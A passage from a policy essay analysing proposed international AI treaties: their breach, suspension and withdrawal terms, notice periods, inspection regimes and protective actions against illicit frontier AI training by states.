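Miotti's treaty would leave the parties to consult one another about disputes. They would have to report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the Security Council, but would negotiate an enforcement agency and access for independent investigators later. Finke proposes a new organisation to specify when AI has become safe enough for the parties to relax the limits.

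### What the other parties could do

If the MIRI agreement's Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, call for sanctions or require the violator to give up AI hardware. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

Article XII lets any party take protective action without waiting for that finding if there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the party must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also announce publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The Council reviews the action and can treat misuse as a violation, but only after the acting state has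 judged the accusation for itself. If that state is the United States or China, it could also block an adverse review.

Scher and colleagues argue that similar agreements leave such threats unstated, and that spelling them out deters cheating and makes it possible to limit the use of force. They hope the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade parties to wait for a ruling. They cite as precedents the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998.

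Those precedents show that states use force against weapons programmes, but they do not establish that doing so is lawful. The UN Charter prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The MIRI agreement relies on Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI system is hard to describe as an armed attack. The parties could promise not to retaliate against one another's protective actions, as the draft provides. But Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other treaties, and the promise would not bind states outside the agreement.

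The other proposals provide no special remedies. Finke assumes that signatories could not shut down one another's AI facilities and that a violator would mainly suffer damage to its reputation.

### The price of leaving

Both MIRI versions use the supreme interests formula of 1963, and neither requires a departing state to say which extraordinary events it relies on.

During the twelve months' notice, however, the departing state must help the other parties certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every chip cluster above the 16-chip threshold. The United States or China would therefore lose nearly all of its large AI data centres.

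Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. They want a departing state to give up its capacity to build superintelligence so that the others have less reason to attack it later. The state remains subject to protective action even after it leaves. They cite the UN sanctions on North Korea under Resolution 1718 as a precedent. That precedent supports only part of their rule, because the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter, whereas Article XII would let individual states use force.

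The agreement has no rule for a state that gives notice of withdrawal and then refuses to dismantle anything. The refusal would violate Article XV, but the article does not make certification a condition of leaving, so the withdrawal would probably still take effect after twelve months. The If Anyone Builds It version lists stronger measures that states could adopt. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either side shut them down permanently. Chips could require regular licences from several countries, or countries could put important facilities on the territory of a third state. The treaty text omits these measures in favour of "minimal deterrence methods".

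Finke would let signatories leave much more quickly than MIRI would, because the two make different assumptions about states outside the agreement. MIRI thinks a coalition led by the United States and China could stop outsiders from building superintelligence. Finke assumes the coalition might fail, and imagines an outside state acquiring enough chips to catch up with the leading signatories. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice to let signatories leave in time to stay ahead.

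If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty is weak support for leaving one out, because it allowed a party to end it with two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. Finke also acknowledges that several parties violated it before Japan gave notice.

Miotti's treaty follows the NPT more closely. A departing state must describe in its notice the extraordinary events that led it to withdraw, but it sends the notice to the UN Secretary-General instead of the Security Council.

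### Article 60 by default

None of the proposals mentions Article 60 in its terms on disputes or withdrawal, so the article would apply to all of them by default. Article XI of the MIRI agreement covers breach but does not prohibit a party from also suspending the treaty. An accuser "may" raise a concern and "may" ask the Council for help. Under the book website's version, the parties "commit to a dispute resolution process", which would give an accused state a somewhat better argument that its accuser must use that process before suspending the treaty. But the commitment's stated purpose is to prevent unnecessary protective actions, not suspensions.

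Secretly training a system above the limit would almost certainly be a material breach. Refusing an inspection might be one too. The preamble of the If Anyone Builds It version says that the treaty's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties", which is good evidence that inspections are essential to its purpose.

An injured party could then argue that the breach had radically changed every party's position and suspend the training limit toward all of them. It would be free under the treaty to build the kind of system the treaty was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

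Suspension would also be much less burdensome than withdrawal. Article XV requires a withdrawing state to dismantle its chips, but a state that only suspended the treaty could keep them. In the INF dispute, the exit clause was the simpler route. But under the MIRI agreement, a government that wanted to resume training would have a strong reason to accuse its partner of a material breach instead of withdrawing, although the other parties might respond with protective action.

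The Vienna Convention's conciliation procedure, under Article 66, would not apply between the United States and China. The United States has not joined the Convention, and China joined in 1997 with a reservation to that article. The two countries would probably still owe each other notice and consultation under customary law.

Finke suggests that parties might also be able to leave under Article 62, the rule on fundamental change of circumstances, if an outside state gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. But Article 62 requires the change to be unforeseen, and the parties could hardly claim that if they had adopted Finke's withdrawal clause because they feared this event.

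### Leaving before a finding

Under each of these texts, a state accused of cheating could give notice of withdrawal before anyone had found that it cheated, because none of them suspends the right to withdraw during a dispute. The length of the notice period therefore determines how much time the other parties have to investigate before the withdrawal takes effect.

If a party to the MIRI agreement were accused on 1 March 2030 and gave notice of withdrawal the same day, it would still have to answer the accusation by 6 March and would remain bound by the agreement until 1 March 2031. Under the book website's version, a majority of the Council could order an inspection and make a finding before then, but under the 2025 version, the United States or China could withhold its consent for the whole year and leave without a finding.

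Under Miotti's treaty, the same state would be free of its obligations on 1 September 2030, and there might be no agency to investigate it. Under Finke's four-month notice period, it would be free on 1 July. A state accused near the end of Finke's five-year term might not need to withdraw, because the agreement could end if the parties failed to agree on new conditions or an extension. New START expired in a similar way in February 2026, while American accusations against Russia were still unresolved.

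## Keeping compliance review working in an AI treaty

In a compliance review, the parties to a treaty, or a body they set up, examine whether a state has kept its obligations and record a finding. If withdrawal is easy, an accuser can skip the review, as the United States did in the INF dispute, or an accused state can try to escape it, as North Korea did in 1993. Either way, there may never be a finding on whether the accused state cheated. An AI treaty that relied on a supreme interests clause alone would have the same weakness.

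### How AI differs from missiles

The Soviet Union ended its violation of the ABM Treaty by demolishing a radar. But a trained AI system is a set of files, so a state could destroy one copy in front of inspectors and keep another. Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that detecting a forbidden training run after the developers have copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors who controlled the chips could probably still limit what a hidden copy did, because running a large model at scale takes many chips.

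Limits on computation also become outdated, because developers get more capable systems from the same amount of computation as their methods improve, whereas a range of 500 km meant the same in 2019 as in 1987. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities by computing for longer when it answers, without any new training. Scher and colleagues would let their agreement's technical body revise the definitions, subject to a veto by the Executive Council, and test permitted models to see whether the limits still fit. If the limits change, an accused state could offer a new defence, that the training was lawful when it began. Negotiators would need to say which limit applies to work already under way.

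Private companies do most AI development and hold most of the records. A government could therefore violate the treaty by failing to control a company, perhaps without knowing what the company was doing. There is precedent for inspecting private businesses. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who would work alongside laboratory and data-centre staff and question them.

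Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every computing job and the chip-hours it used. They estimate that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried to deceive the auditors. That might be accurate enough for their purpose of checking how a company divides its computing power between research and other uses, but it would not be enough to enforce a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. If 100,000 H100 chips each perform about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 6 per cent of their work reaches that ceiling in about four days.

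In other respects AI resembles earlier arms control problems. Training a frontier system takes thousands of specialised chips. According to Scher and colleagues, one H100 chip draws 700 watts, and satellites can spot sites that house more than 10,000 of them. Inspectors can therefore find evidence before the system exists, as American intelligence did with the unfinished radar at Krasnoyarsk.

Governments would also have to agree on how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They could not settle the number through seismology, because each government was weighing the risk of cheating against the risk of spying. The treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests. Inspections under an AI treaty would raise the same fear of spying, since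 one data centre may serve customers, the military and a forbidden project.

### Three, six or twelve months' notice

Suppose a treaty between states A and B forbids an AI system that takes nine months to build. B starts work in secret on 1 January 2030, gives notice of withdrawal on 1 May and finishes the system on 1 October. A obeys the ban until the treaty ends, then needs nine months to build its own.

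| Notice period | Treaty ends | Inspection time between notice and completion, if inspections continue | The same, if inspections stop at notice | B's lead over A if nobody finds the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 August 2030 | 3 months | None | 7 months |
| 6 months | 1 November 2030 | 5 months | None | 10 months |
| 12 months | 1 May 2031 | 5 months | None | 16 months |

Doubling the notice from three months to six gives inspectors two more months to find the project before B completes it. Extending it to twelve months gives them no further time, because B finishes on 1 October either way.

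If the inspectors need four months, they find the project on 1 September, a month before B finishes. B is still in the treaty then if the notice period is six or twelve months, but has already left if it is three. The four-month period that Finke recommends would end the treaty that same day. If the inspectors need seven months, only the twelve-month period is long enough, and they find the system two months after B could have begun copying it. Their finding would support a claim against B but would come too late to stop the system.

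If inspections stop when B gives notice, each extra month of notice adds a month to B's lead, because A goes on obeying the ban while B works. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. Whether or not they are right about China, the last column of the table shows how much an honest state could lose. A could avoid that loss by suspending the treaty for breach, but it would need evidence, and B would have shut out the inspectors, who are best placed to find it.

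Negotiators could also give inspectors more time by making the forbidden system slower to build. Scher and colleagues would allow limits on yearly chip production, so that a state could not stockpile chips and then build the system quickly after leaving the treaty.

### What major powers might accept

Any restriction on leaving could keep the United States or China from signing. Averell Harriman warned in 1963 that the Senate might reject a test ban without a withdrawal clause. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, one of the earlier treaties in Finke's survey, has a much stricter exit. It requires twelve months' notice, and a departing state that is at war stays bound until the war ends. No nuclear-armed state has signed it, although they object to the whole ban, not just the exit terms.

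Finke also warns that a state with too little freedom under an agreement becomes more likely to violate it. China may have another reason to want an easy exit. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

A government has less reason to leave a treaty if it can see that the treaty works. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds the condition that each side must be confident enough that the other is also constrained. That confidence has to come largely from inspection.

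In the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted up to twenty short-notice inspections a year, but each kept the right to leave on six months' notice. This suggests that major powers are more likely to accept terms that keep inspectors at work than terms that stop a state from leaving.

Researchers, officials and lawyers have published some of the possible terms, though often for different treaties. Other terms are inferred from disputes over earlier agreements.

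| Design choice | Main case | Published proposal | Inference from the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finding before suspension or exit | INF, 2019 | Waldock, a required procedure for breach claims in general | A 60-day deadline, for suspension only |
| Review during the notice period | North Korea, 1993 | The UN panel of 2004; Scher and colleagues | Notice stops running while a state refuses inspectors |
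| Suspension of only the obligation breached | New START, 2023 | Anderson, for the INF Treaty; Zisette, on keeping verification going | A cap on what the injured state may do |
| A time limit on suspension | CFE, 2007–2023 | Zisette, for treaties in general | Renewal every 90 days |
| Responsibility after exit | North Korea, 2003 | The UN panel of 2004; the Vienna Group of Ten; Scher and colleagues | Sealed records, and a panel that finishes open cases |
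| A prewritten breach procedure | Iran, 2025 | Daley; Wagman; Scher and colleagues | An extra inspection as the first consequence |
| A fixed term | New START, 2026 | Finke | Inspections in open cases continue after expiry |

### A finding before suspension or exit

The United States suspended the INF Treaty based on its own finding of a breach, without an opinion from an independent body. An AI treaty could require an accuser to first take its evidence to an independent panel and wait up to sixty days for a ruling. The accuser could then suspend the treaty whether or not the panel had ruled. The ruling could be merely advisory, which might make the panel easier for major powers to accept.

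Sixty days is a long time if the accusation is true. In the example, B would use two of its five remaining months. Meanwhile, the accuser could take easily reversible steps, such as halting chip sales to the accused state.

Barring an accused state from withdrawing until the review panel reaches a finding is much harder to defend. A rival could accuse an honest state just to keep it in the treaty, and accuse it again when the first complaint failed. A strict deadline and a limit of one complaint would reduce this abuse, but an accused state that faced a sudden threat from a country outside the treaty would still have to wait for the finding before it could leave. It would be better to let the accused state leave on schedule and require the panel to report before it goes.

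### Review that continues after notice

The UN panel of 2004 and Scher and colleagues both proposed checks during the notice period. But a departing state can refuse to admit inspectors, as North Korea did in 1993.

A treaty cannot force a state to admit inspectors, but it can penalize refusal. Refusal is easy to prove, so an AI treaty could pause the withdrawal notice period on any day a state turned inspectors away. Only the treaty's technical body would certify a refusal, and the treaty might cap the total extension at six months, to protect honest states from inspectors who invented obstacles. A state could ignore the rule and leave anyway, but it would then be openly in breach.

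Spying is a harder problem, because a departing state is about to become an open competitor. Daley wants monitoring that lets the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. Shih, Song and colleagues describe methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), but caution that some are more mature than others.

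Tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready to deploy, according to the LessWrong post *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026). A pause agreed today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. This would be expensive, but it would simplify checks during a notice period, because inspectors at known sites would mainly need to confirm that the machines were off.

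### Suspending only the obligation breached

After Russia suspended New START, the United States could no longer check the warhead limit reliably. If an AI treaty followed Anderson's suggestion for the INF Treaty, a state could respond to another state's secret training run by suspending only the training limit, while keeping its own data centres open to inspectors.

Few governments would want to open their facilities to a rival that had just cheated. The United States barred Russian inspectors in 2023 for much the same reason. Using inspectors from a neutral body would make the duty to keep allowing inspections easier to accept. The injured state would also benefit from this duty, because it could keep checking whether the violator had stopped.

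A more serious difficulty is that suspending only the training limit could let the injured state build the system the treaty exists to prevent. Negotiators could let the injured state train only up to the level the violator had reached, by analogy with the rule that countermeasures must be proportionate. Both countries would still be closer to building such a system, but neither could use the other's breach as an excuse to go further.

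### A time limit on suspension

An AI treaty could adopt the kind of time limit on suspensions that Zisette recommends, to prevent one from lasting as long as Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty. A suspension could lapse after ninety days unless the suspending state renewed it with evidence that the breach continued.

This could hurt an honest state whose rival was still cheating but had become better at hiding it. The suspending state should therefore be able to renew on its original evidence for as long as the accused state refused inspectors. The rule would do little against a government that suspended on a pretext, since that government could renew on the same pretext. But the government would have to defend its claim four times a year, and other parties could ask each time why it had not gone to the panel.

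### Responsibility that survives exit

A state that leaves the treaty is still liable for its earlier breaches, but that liability is difficult to enforce. Sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and compensation cannot undo the copying of an AI system.

Preserving the evidence is a more modest aim. A treaty could require companies to keep their computing logs under seal after their country withdrew. The technical body would hold a digital fingerprint of each file so it could detect any later change. The panel would finish the cases it had opened before the withdrawal.

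Daley gives a strong reason to resist this. Future AI systems may be able to extract secrets from stored data that looks harmless today. Keeping the logs in their home country would reduce the risk, because the technical body would hold only the fingerprints. The state that left could still refuse to produce the logs, but other governments could draw their own conclusions from the refusal.

### A breach procedure written in advance

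Britain, France and Germany could restore UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 because negotiators had settled the steps and deadlines ten years earlier. Daley proposes that parties to an AI agreement likewise decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. The graduated consequences might include closer inspection or loss of access to the other side's market. Wagman proposes that governments also agree on warning signs, such as an unusual rise in computing use, that would require developers to slow or pause specified work before anyone builds a dangerous system.

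The United States and China have less reason than Iran had to accept a procedure like snapback. If it too required no proof of a violation, a false accusation could succeed.

Daley's graduated consequences partly answer both objections. Governments could impose trade measures themselves, without a UN vote that a permanent member could veto. If the first consequence were always an extra inspection, a falsely accused state would lose some time and secrecy but would also have a chance to clear itself.

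### A fixed term

Under Finke's five-year term, major powers might accept strict exit terms that they would refuse to accept indefinitely. But Finke also sees a weakness in fixed terms. If companies are confident that governments will not renew the agreement, they can spend its last months preparing to speed up. Opponents of the treaty can also use the expiry date to plan when to press governments to let it lapse.

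A fixed term could also end before the parties had resolved an accusation, as happened with New START. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by continuing inspections for six months after expiry in any case a party had already opened. If the treaty in the example expired on 1 August 2030 and A had opened a case in July, inspectors could keep working until 1 February 2031. The extension would give them two more months to inspect before B finished its system.

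A state might open a baseless case in the last week just to keep inspecting its rival. To limit the harm, only the inspections would continue, and only at the sites named in the complaint. The training limit would end on time, so an honest state could resume its work under observation.
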